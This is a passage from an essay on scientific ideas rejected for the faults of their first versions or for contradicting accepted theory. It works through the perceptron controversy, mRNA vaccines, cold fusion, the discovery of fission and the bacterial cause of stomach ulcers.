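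Stent thought that scientists could reasonably leave premature claims alone. He gave the example of psychologists who reported in the 1960s that they had transferred memories between animals by injecting extracts from trained ones. Few neurophysiologists tried to check the claim, and Stent saw no point in checking, since even a true result would not have connected with anything they knew about the brain. The chemist Michael Polanyi took a similar view of the rejection of his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. The theory, published in 1914–1916, seemed to contradict the new understanding of electrical forces, and leading authorities thought it ridiculous. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how he could be right, yet Polanyi later wrote that the error "could not have been avoided", because scientists have to presume that evidence against their accepted picture is wrong.

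That is a good reason not to rely on a premature claim, but a weaker reason not to pursue it. In 1944 geneticists had solid reasons not to accept that genes are made of DNA. Avery's colleague Alfred Mirsky argued that traces of protein might have caused the effect, and Avery and his coauthors conceded that some other substance might be responsible. But Chargaff said the paper was the decisive influence in turning his laboratory to DNA. His results removed the main reason for thinking Avery's conclusion impossible. If Chargaff had followed Stent's advice, the missing logical steps would have taken longer to find.

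The harm from ignoring an idea therefore depends on whether anyone could have used it. Earlier attention to Takeda and Shiraishi's calculation would probably have achieved little, because experimenters did not yet have the sheets. Lederberg thought the more remarkable neglect in genetics was of Fred Griffith's 1928 experiment, which Avery built on. Griffith had shown that dead bacteria could pass traits to living ones. Avery's institute took up the finding, but other microbiologists and geneticists largely failed to explore it. Lederberg estimated that they could have done the important experiments at least twenty years earlier than they did.

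## Ideas rejected for the faults of their first version

Microbiologists mostly left Griffith's experiment alone without giving a reason. Experts can also hold up a good idea when their reason is correct, because what they say about the idea's first version may not be true of the idea. The error tends to build up like this:

1. The first version of an idea has a real defect.
2. Experts describe the defect correctly.
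3. They, or people who hear of their work, take the defect for a limit of the whole idea.
4. Funders and students go elsewhere.
5. Nobody does the work that would remove the defect, and its survival looks like proof that it is permanent.

Neural networks and messenger RNA medicines both went through something close to this, although neither history follows the list exactly.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

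A neural network is a system of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that people train with examples instead of programming with rules. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced one of the earliest, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) presented it as a theory of how the brain stores information and uses it to recognise things. Rosenblatt (1962) still described it as primarily a brain model, and "by no means" a complete one.

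Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark 1 perceptron, had a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed connections ran from the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by an adjustable weight, added the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Training adjusted the weights whenever the machine gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of the weights would solve a task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of adjustments. Marvin Minsky of MIT, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, later admitted that he hadn't believed this claim at first.

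The publicity went well beyond the result. At a July 1958 press event held by the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the work, a simulated perceptron judged whether a square lay on the left or right of a field and was correct 97 times in 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron responded only to how far patterns overlapped on the grid, so it could not have told randomly placed squares from triangles of about the same size. Rosenblatt complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

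### What Minsky and Papert proved

The usual example of the perceptron's weakness is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two inputs connect directly to an output unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. Each pair of input values constrains w₁, w₂ and θ.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
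| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights works.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input, and a weight of −2 from the extra unit. Its totals for the four rows of the table are 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which gives the correct answer every time.

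This was already known in 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or as an example and had said that networks with enough layers could compute any such function. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert studied the harder question of what a perceptron can compute when each association unit receives signals from only part of the picture. Without that restriction, a single association unit could compute the whole function, leaving nothing to study. Such a perceptron can easily compute exclusive-or, because an association unit connected to both inputs can serve as the extra unit. But exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. On the Mark 1, that unit would have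 needed 400 connections, while Rosenblatt allowed 40.

They also proved that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its association units covers only a small area. Their proof uses a long figure whose ends are too far apart for any unit to cover both. Each end can be drawn in two ways, chosen so that the original figure is in two pieces, changing either end alone joins them, and changing both ends leaves two pieces again. For the perceptron to answer correctly, its total must rise past the threshold when either end changes alone. Because no unit covers both ends, changing both adds the two increases together, so the total is higher still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece. This is the exclusive-or contradiction again, with the two ends as the inputs.

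Limiting the number of points per unit instead of the area doesn't help. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would have to be connected to many hundreds of points. For some other patterns, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, so no simple device could store the weights. But an ordinary computer program needs very little memory to check whether a figure is in one piece.

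The book offered little more than a guess about networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They also observed, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, that limiting the connections at every layer limits the whole network. That is true, but the limit rises quickly with each layer. A second-layer unit with 40 connections, each from a unit that has 40 of its own, can draw on 1,600 points, four times as many as the Mark 1 had.

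### How the theorems became a verdict on neural networks

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and his account doesn't support the popular story that one book killed a thriving field. Besides Rosenblatt's group, the main American projects were Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University and one at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). All three groups knew they needed more than one layer of adjustable weights, but none could find a good way to train multiple layers. When a network gives a wrong answer, it is easy to see how to correct the weights leading into the output unit, but hard to tell which earlier unit caused the error. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

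By the mid-1960s Widrow had turned to antennas, where his training rule for a single unit worked very well, and engineers at Bell Laboratories were using the rule to clean up telephone signals. The SRI group, which was running out of money, hired one of Minsky's students and began building a mobile robot. The robot used the rival symbolic approach to artificial intelligence, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. That approach later produced expert systems. Two of the three groups had therefore left neural-network research before *Perceptrons* appeared, and they left because experienced people had failed to remove the defect.

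Rosenblatt was also short of money before the book came out. According to Marvin Denicoff of ONR, ONR could offer him grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could fund projects with hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed the symbolic approach. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and Rosenblatt later lost most of his remaining grants because an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required military research to have direct military relevance. He kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

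Almost nobody was left to object when readers took *Perceptrons* as a verdict on neural networks in general. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block did object, in a 1970 review. He wrote that perceptron researchers had regarded the simple machine as "a temporary handhold" and that its critics had mistaken it for the final structure. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of the brain, but it didn't help anyone who wanted a useful machine. By 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the symbolic approach, were citing the lack of competing hypotheses as evidence for it. This was weak evidence, because research on neural networks, the main competitor, had lost its funding and most of its researchers.

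Olazaran, a sociologist, concludes that nothing in the criticism was intrinsically compelling and that the winners prevailed because they had stronger allies. This conclusion is too strong for the theorems, which are correct, but it fits the guess about multilayer networks much better, since neither side had much evidence on that question.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, gives the critics' side. He admits to some hostility, and to wanting to stop money from going to practical applications he considered misleading. But he says the purpose of *Perceptrons* was to find out which tasks such machines are good for, and that more than half of the book reports things they can do. He blames the culture of artificial intelligence, in which everybody was looking for one mechanism to explain all intelligence, so a limit on some tasks counted as a failure on all of them.

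The book supports him up to a point, since Minsky and Papert wrote that they were not opposed to machines that learn. But they also gave readers some encouragement to take the book as a general verdict. They wrote that most of the literature on perceptrons was "without scientific value", and in 1981, before neural networks came back, Minsky told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

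### Removing the defect

The method that eventually trained networks with several layers is called backpropagation. A perceptron's units switch abruptly from off to on, so a small change to an early weight usually has no effect on the output, and the trainer can't tell which way to adjust it. If each unit's output rises smoothly instead, calculus gives the effect of every weight on the final error. Suppose an input x passes through a weight w to a middle unit, which passes its signal through a weight v to an output unit. If the error is half the square of the difference between the output and the target, then a small change in w changes the error at the rate

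(output − target) × (slope of output unit) × v × (slope of middle unit) × x

The calculation starts with the error at the output and works backwards, which gives the method its name. With units that switch abruptly, both slopes are zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero and can't show how to adjust the weights.

Control engineers had published a calculation similar to backpropagation by 1969. Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, told Olazaran that he took a version with smooth units to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky also remembered the idea, and told Olazaran he had considered it impractical, partly because methods that improve a system in small steps tend to get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Werbos's examiners thought the neural network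 application was not enough for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting in his 1974 thesis. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams developed backpropagation for neural networks again, and this time it caught on.

Seymour Papert was skeptical of the new neural networks. One had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn exclusive-or, and he warned that nobody had shown such methods would work on problems of realistic size. He also thought new computers did not explain the revival, because the influential demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody did them then.

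Computing power did hold back larger networks. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that networks big enough to be useful would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon twenty years earlier. Dismissal therefore probably delayed the small experiments by a decade or more, but the practical successes by much less. Those became common after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton's network won the leading image-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the test images, against 26% for the next-best entry. The network learned by backpropagation from more than a million labelled images, so Papert's warning about size proved wrong for an important practical problem.

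### What an expert could have known in 1969

A well-informed computer scientist who had just finished reading *Perceptrons* could have known the following:

- A perceptron with one adjustable layer and limited connections cannot do certain simple tasks, however long anyone trains it.
- Networks with more layers can do those tasks, because anyone can work out suitable weights for exclusive-or by hand.
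- Several capable groups had spent years trying to train such networks and had failed.
- Nobody had proved that training them was impossible, and the book itself called the question open.

On this evidence, it was reasonable to ignore the newspaper predictions and to refuse money for a bigger perceptron of the same kind. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless, and he was probably right. It was also reasonable to expect slow progress on training, but not to treat the problem as settled and leave almost nobody working on it.

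The "sterile" remark was labelled a guess and came with an invitation to refute it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", but the people who repeated it as a finding and based funding decisions on it made the worse mistake.

### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA medicines give a patient's own cells the instructions for making a protein. Katalin Karikó first applied for a grant to develop this idea in 1990, at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the web page *Dr. Katalin Karikó (born 1955)*. In the laboratory, cells given messenger RNA made proteins that they would not otherwise have made. But in animals the molecule broke down quickly, and it set off a massive inflammatory response because the immune system treated it as an invader.

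Most funders turned Karikó down. By 1995 panels had rejected numerous applications and an attempt to raise money from New York investors had failed, according to WIRED's *How mRNA went from a scientific backwater to a pandemic crusher*. That year the university told her to give up the research or accept a demotion and a pay cut, Fortune (2023) reports. She took the demotion, which Medical Brief's *Researcher demoted by university wins Nobel Prize* attributes to her failure to win funding. The demotion therefore followed from the funders' refusals and should not be counted as a separate verdict on messenger RNA. The refusals also left her with less money to produce results that might have persuaded the next panel, in addition to any penalty that panels impose on very novel proposals.

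Karikó later teamed up with the immunologist Drew Weissman, but they still failed to get most of the grants they applied for. In a press report reposted on Slashdot, Weissman recalled the reviewers' message as "mRNA will not be a good therapeutic, so don't bother".

Karikó and Weissman found the clue to the inflammation in a control sample. Transfer RNA, a different kind of RNA that helps cells assemble proteins, did not provoke the immune reaction, so RNA in itself could not be the cause. They chemically altered some of the building blocks of RNA, made strands from them and exposed immune cells to the strands. Many alterations suppressed the reaction, and one change to the building block containing uracil was especially effective, according to Advanced Science News' *Pioneers in Science*.

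The 2005 paper reporting this met the rejections and silence described earlier. It brought no additional funding, and the university still refused Karikó tenure, Deseret News (2023) reports. She and Weissman founded a company, but after a dispute with the university over the patents, the rights went to another firm and then to BioNTech and Moderna, according to PharmaVoice. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013. In 2015 she and Weissman reported delivering messenger RNA to mice in fatty particles, which keep it from breaking down and help it enter cells, as Medical Xpress (2023) explains. In 2020 BioNTech and its partner Pfizer brought out a Covid-19 vaccine containing the altered building block, as did Moderna. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023, and the university has earned more than $1 billion from licensing the patents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

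### What a reviewer could have known in 1995 and in 2005

In 1995 a careful reviewer could have known that synthetic messenger RNA was fragile and that experiments with it often went badly. The reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the molecule as it then existed would make a poor drug, and a panel short of money could have preferred another applicant. But the reviewer would also have known that human cells are full of their own messenger RNA, which does not normally cause inflammation. Something about the natural molecule, or the way cells handle it, had to make it tolerable, and researchers could try to find out what. The molecule's poor prospects as a drug did not mean the research wasn't worth doing, because the refused grants would have paid for the kind of work that might have improved it.

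After 2005, anyone who had read the paper could see that the objection about inflammation was out of date. The objection about breakdown still held, and until someone had a good way to deliver the molecule, a company could reasonably hesitate to invest. The doubts of the following decade were therefore partly poor judgement and partly reasonable.

The fragility of mRNA also mattered more for some uses than for others. Someone with an inherited disease may need a missing protein for life, so rapid breakdown is a serious drawback. A vaccine only has to make cells produce a protein for long enough to alert the immune system. Karikó's 1990 application proposed gene therapy, so a reviewer had more reason to worry about breakdown than if it had proposed a vaccine.

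### Telling a removable defect from a permanent one

An expert can list an objection's assumptions and check whether the idea needs them. Minsky and Papert's theorems assume a single adjustable layer and limited connections, but a machine that learns from examples need not have either. Messenger RNA made from ordinary building blocks caused inflammation, but a medicine can use altered ones. The objection to a perpetual motion machine, however, applies to every version because it rests on the conservation of energy.

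It also helps to look for something similar that already lacks the defect, even if it was made by hand or exists only in nature, as with the hand-built exclusive-or network and the transfer RNA. Such an example shows that the defect can be absent, but not that anyone knows how to remove it. Working out the weights for two inputs on paper gives no method for finding thousands of weights automatically, which Widrow could not do.

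Failed attempts to fix a fault are stronger evidence that it is permanent when the attempts differ more from one another. According to Werbos, Minsky told him that everyone who modelled neurons used units that were either on or off. If so, the failures of the 1960s were good evidence about training networks of on-off units, but much weaker evidence about training networks in general. Fewer people had tried to make messenger RNA less inflammatory, so the lack of a solution in 1995 was even weaker evidence that the fault was permanent.

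An expert who had reviewed all this in 1969 would not have known that neural networks would succeed. The sensible conclusion was that training several layers was an open problem with unknown odds of a solution. Work on it needed few enough resources for a few people to pursue it, but no one should have relied on its success.

Both of these cases are famous because someone removed the defect, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. In the 1960s Rosenblatt divided his time between perceptrons and experiments on rats to test memory transfer, the idea that Stent thought neurophysiologists were right to ignore. Memory transfer never became an accepted finding. A funder at the time who backed Rosenblatt's unpopular ideas would have paid for both lines of work.

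## Ideas rejected because they contradict accepted theory

A physicist can reject a new perpetual motion machine without seeing the drawings, because conservation of energy has survived so many tests. This kind of rejection is usually sound reasoning, though outsiders often take it for closed-mindedness.

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that accepted theory is wrong on some point. Suppose also that an experiment on that point would always detect a real effect, and would show a false one 1 time in 20 if there were no effect. Each independent positive result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 20.

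| Independent positive results | Chance that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |

With these invented numbers, the physicist is right to disbelieve the first report and wrong to still disbelieve after the fourth. The second conclusion holds only if the experimenters are not all making the same mistake, because four laboratories that measure heat in the same faulty way have in effect done one experiment. A starting figure of one in 10,000 is fair when the report contradicts a theory that experimenters have tested hard on the point in dispute, but far too low when it contradicts a belief that everyone holds and few people have checked.

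### Cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. They had passed electricity through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, using electrodes made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), they reported getting more energy out than they put in, and detecting neutrons and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen.

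The claim conflicted with nuclear physics in two ways. Nuclei repel one another because they are all positively charged, so fusion researchers heat them to millions of degrees to push them close enough to fuse. Palladium at room temperature doesn't force them together in any comparable way. Deuterium nuclei inside the metal also normally sit farther apart than the two nuclei in a molecule of deuterium gas, which doesn't fuse.

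The second conflict concerned the neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they produce a neutron and a form of helium, and otherwise they produce tritium and a proton. Producing one watt of heat this way would take about 1.7 trillion fusions per second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons. Anyone who stood a metre away for an hour would probably die. If a cell produced watts of heat and its inventors stayed healthy, it was not fusing deuterium in any way that physicists knew. Believers therefore needed two unknown mechanisms, one to overcome the repulsion between nuclei and another to account for the missing neutrons.

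Scientists around the world tried the experiment anyway. Ball recounts in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that Fleischmann and Pons had revealed little about their method, so the others had to guess at much of it. After a few false alarms, they found no convincing neutrons or gamma rays. Some saw excess heat, but rarely and never consistently, and within months most scientists had dismissed the claim. Failures to repeat an experiment are weak evidence against it when nobody has the full method. The missing neutrons were much stronger evidence, because deuterium fusing in the known way would emit neutrons whatever the method.

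In 2015 Matthew Trevithick of Google began organising a re-examination of cold fusion, reasoning that earlier failures might have been technical. Google spent $10 million, and about 30 researchers took part. A group in Italy had long claimed that nickel powders give off excess heat in hydrogen gas, but the researchers tested 420 samples and found none that did. A team in California repeated a 1990s experiment that had reportedly produced tritium, ran it for weeks at a time, and saw no increase in tritium. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published in Nature in 2019, reported that these efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect".

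The Google-funded researchers left one version of the claim largely untested. Some believers hold that fusion starts only when palladium contains at least 0.875 hydrogen atoms for each atom of metal, compared with about 0.7 normally. The researchers exceeded that level only twice in several dozen tests, according to Physics World, and therefore say that cold fusion remains possible. Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m* reports that Oxford physicist Frank Close replied that nobody can prove a negative, and that he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested it in this. Close was right that cold fusion is unlikely. Believers can always say that it needs conditions nobody has yet created, so the untested range does not make it more likely.

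Even so, the Google researchers had a reasonable complaint. They wrote that the failures of 1989 had in effect disqualified the whole subject from further study, and hydrogen's behavior inside palladium is interesting whether or not it fuses. In 2025 Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, one of the leaders of the Google project, and his colleagues reported an experiment in which they fired a beam of deuterium at palladium. They raised the rate of fusion by 15% by using electricity to load more deuterium into the metal. The device produces about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia (2025). As Ball explains, this doesn't vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, because the beam causes fusion in the ordinary way, by high-speed collisions. Scientists were right to reject the 1989 claim, but some of them probably went too far in treating all related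 research as disreputable.

### What Rutherford called moonshine

Ernest Rutherford's famous but mistaken dismissal of atomic power looks similar at first. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected useful power from atoms were talking "moonshine". The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan twelve years later.

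Reporters recorded Rutherford's remark about atomic power in different words. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a version in which he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and with those limits it was true. In The Times's report, he dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms, according to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), was just as sweeping and called such hopes "the merest moonshine".

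Whatever his exact words, Rutherford was discussing a particular process, which John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had demonstrated the year before at his laboratory in Cambridge. They had used a machine to fire protons at lithium, splitting its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton carried. But only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electronvolts, the experimenters would have to put in two trillion electronvolts to get 17 million back, more than 100,000 times as much energy as they got out.

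American newspapers asked other scientists, and most agreed with Rutherford. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, thought getting power from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was wrong about shooting protons at lithium, since nobody has ever made a power source that way.

Rutherford's arithmetic was therefore right, but it did not apply to all nuclear reactions. Accepted theory did not forbid nuclear power. By the early 1920s physicists could calculate from atomic masses that nuclei stored enormous energy, and their figures implied that splitting heavy nuclei would release some of it. They knew of no reaction that would do this. In every reaction observed, either a nucleus lost only a small fragment or a light nucleus such as lithium split, and experimenters used more energy than they recovered. Four decades of such results were good evidence against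 power from known reactions, but little evidence against power from an undiscovered one.

According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew this and deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. Jenkin's view has some support, since around 1930 Rutherford told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. But in a public lecture in January 1936, Rutherford said that slow neutrons, the uncharged particles discovered in 1932, opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to make large numbers of them using little energy. He would have been unlikely to point out the most promising route to atomic energy if he were trying to hide the prospect of it.

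### Szilard's chain reaction

The moonshine remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London. He went to Cambridge and proposed using protons from one nuclear reaction to drive another. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford threw him out of his office. Rutherford was right to reject the proposal, because it relied on the inefficient collisions he had been talking about.

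Szilard then had a much better idea, a chain reaction driven by neutrons. A nucleus doesn't repel a neutron, because a neutron has no charge. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could trigger two more reactions, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After ten steps there would be about a thousand neutrons, and after twenty about a million. Nobody would have to supply the energy for each new collision, so Rutherford's calculation wouldn't apply.

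Szilard filed patents on the nuclear chain reaction from 1934 and assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and British physicists showed no enthusiasm for helping him look. He wrongly suspected beryllium and later indium. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he gave up the search and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the reaction he needed, in Berlin that same month.

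Hahn and Strassmann's discovery could have come four years earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 but thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium, because everybody expected a struck nucleus to change only a little. Chemists spent years trying to identify the products. Hahn and Strassmann thought one of them was radium, but they could not separate it from the barium they had added as a carrier, because it was itself barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They reported the result but conceded that it went "against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and that unusual coincidences might have misled them.

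Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could behave like a drop of liquid. A neutron could make it wobble and stretch until the repulsion between its two ends pushed it apart. They calculated the energy released in two ways, from the repulsion of the fragments and from the loss of mass, and both gave about 200 million electronvolts. Frisch named the process fission. Accepted theory helped the new idea in this case, because it allowed them to explain the surprising result within days.

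### How quickly physicists changed their minds

When Otto Frisch told Niels Bohr about fission in early January 1939, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier, Bohr had said that the more physicists learned, the more remote practical nuclear energy seemed. Frisch detected the fission fragments electrically on 13 January, a team at Columbia University did so on 25 January, and laboratories in Washington and Baltimore followed on 28 January.

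At Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer first gave his colleague Luis Alvarez a theoretical proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later, Alvarez showed him the huge pulses that fission produced on an oscilloscope. Badash and colleagues report that within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and that he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

The table at the start of this section helps explain why fission persuaded people within weeks and cold fusion never did. Chemists and physicists had confirmed fission by unrelated methods, so a shared mistake was unlikely, and any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the test in a day or two. Researchers who tried to repeat the Utah cold fusion experiment got at most a small, erratic excess of heat.

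Physicists remained divided on whether fission had a use. In April 1939 Bohr argued that nobody could separate enough of the rare kind of uranium that fissions easily, and said that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was nearly right about the effort, which eventually cost the United States two billion dollars, but he had not expected any country to undertake it.

### Fermi's ten per cent

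A nuclear chain reaction was possible only if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Around the beginning of February 1939, Szilard asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi, who had moved to New York, that it probably did and that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

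The story comes from Szilard, who had an interest in telling it because he turned out to be right. Still, ten per cent was a defensible estimate. Nobody had yet looked for the neutrons, and Frisch had at first reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible because natural uranium deposits haven't blown up.

If the chance of danger is ten per cent, a precaution is worth taking when its burden is less than a tenth of the harm it would prevent if the danger were real. Testing the idea was extremely cheap by that standard. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium to make neutrons. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn observed the neutrons from fission in a single afternoon. Fermi also ran his own experiment, despite his doubts.

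Fermi and Szilard disagreed about secrecy. Szilard later wrote that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. Fermi agreed in March to delay publication, but saw no further point in silence after a French team under Frédéric Joliot published its own finding of neutrons. A second French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, though the correct figure is about 2.5. Within a week German officials had met to discuss uranium and decided to secure all the stocks in the country, and the British government was trying to buy uranium from Belgium.

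A few months of silence would have lost the physicists some credit and slowed their research, but these were small losses compared with a one in ten chance of helping Nazi Germany towards an atomic bomb. Silence would have worked only if laboratories in several countries had cooperated, which was a good reason to start asking them earlier. The need for cooperation did not justify calling the danger remote.

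### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Doctors in the early 1980s had much weaker grounds for rejecting the bacterial theory of ulcers than physicists had for rejecting cold fusion. They generally believed that ulcers came from too much acid, and drugs that reduced acid did heal them, but the ulcers usually returned when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors also widely believed that the acid kept bacteria from living in the stomach, though few people had tested this carefully. So when a pathologist saw bacteria there, it was natural to suspect contamination.

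Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, first noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining in 1979. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor, examined 100 patients who were having gastroscopies and reported their results in The Lancet in 1984. They found the bacteria in 58 patients, including almost all of those with ulcers. Laboratories could also grow the organism, now called Helicobacter pylori, so contamination was a poor explanation.

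These results showed that bacteria lived in the stomach and that ulcer patients usually had them, but not that the bacteria caused the ulcers. Many infected patients had no ulcer, and the bacteria might simply have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the organism. *Science advances one funeral at a time* presents this as his way of proving the theory when nobody would listen. He developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. This was good evidence, from one person, that the bacteria could start the inflammation, but it did not settle whether they caused ulcers.

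To test whether the bacteria caused ulcers, Marshall's group tried killing the bacteria to see whether the ulcers stayed away, and published the trial in 1988. Within a year, ulcers had returned in about four in five of the patients who were still infected, but in only about one in five of those cleared of the bacteria. Other researchers confirmed the result in larger trials, and in 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

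Some people attribute the slow acceptance of Marshall's work on ulcers to stubbornness among experts. Marshall recalled being met with disbelief, and in 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected his report for its annual meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions. Others see a normal delay. Researchers had to recruit ulcer patients, treat them and follow them for a year, so a first trial and a round of larger ones could easily take six to eight years. On this view, testing the idea took up most of the decade between the Lancet paper and the 1994 recommendation.

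The second reading better explains medical practice, since doctors could reasonably go on treating acid until researchers had tried the alternative. The first reading fits the reception of the research. The meeting's organizers accepted five in six submissions, and they could have found a few minutes for a surprising observation that any pathologist with a microscope could check. Antibiotics were also cheap and familiar, so funders could have paid for bigger trials as soon as the Lancet paper appeared. That might have saved a few years, though not the whole decade.

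### Do opponents have to die?

In these cases, experienced experts came to accept ideas they had opposed. Oppenheimer changed his mind in an afternoon, and most ulcer specialists changed theirs within about ten years, far less than a working lifetime. The physicist Max Planck thought this seldom happens. He wrote that opponents of a scientific truth instead die, and younger scientists who have known the idea from the start take their place.

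A few cases can't settle the matter, but researchers can test the principle's prediction that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) tested it on scientists deciding whether to accept evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and found that age was a minor factor. Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists tended to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones.

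The best evidence for Planck's view comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an automatic measure of similarity between papers to define the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had been working, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died. Before the deaths, the two groups followed the same trend.

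After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers before the death, so the estimated net change was a rise of about 5%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The deaths mainly changed who was working in the subfield. The extra papers by non-collaborators were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and most of them cited none of the dead scientist's work.

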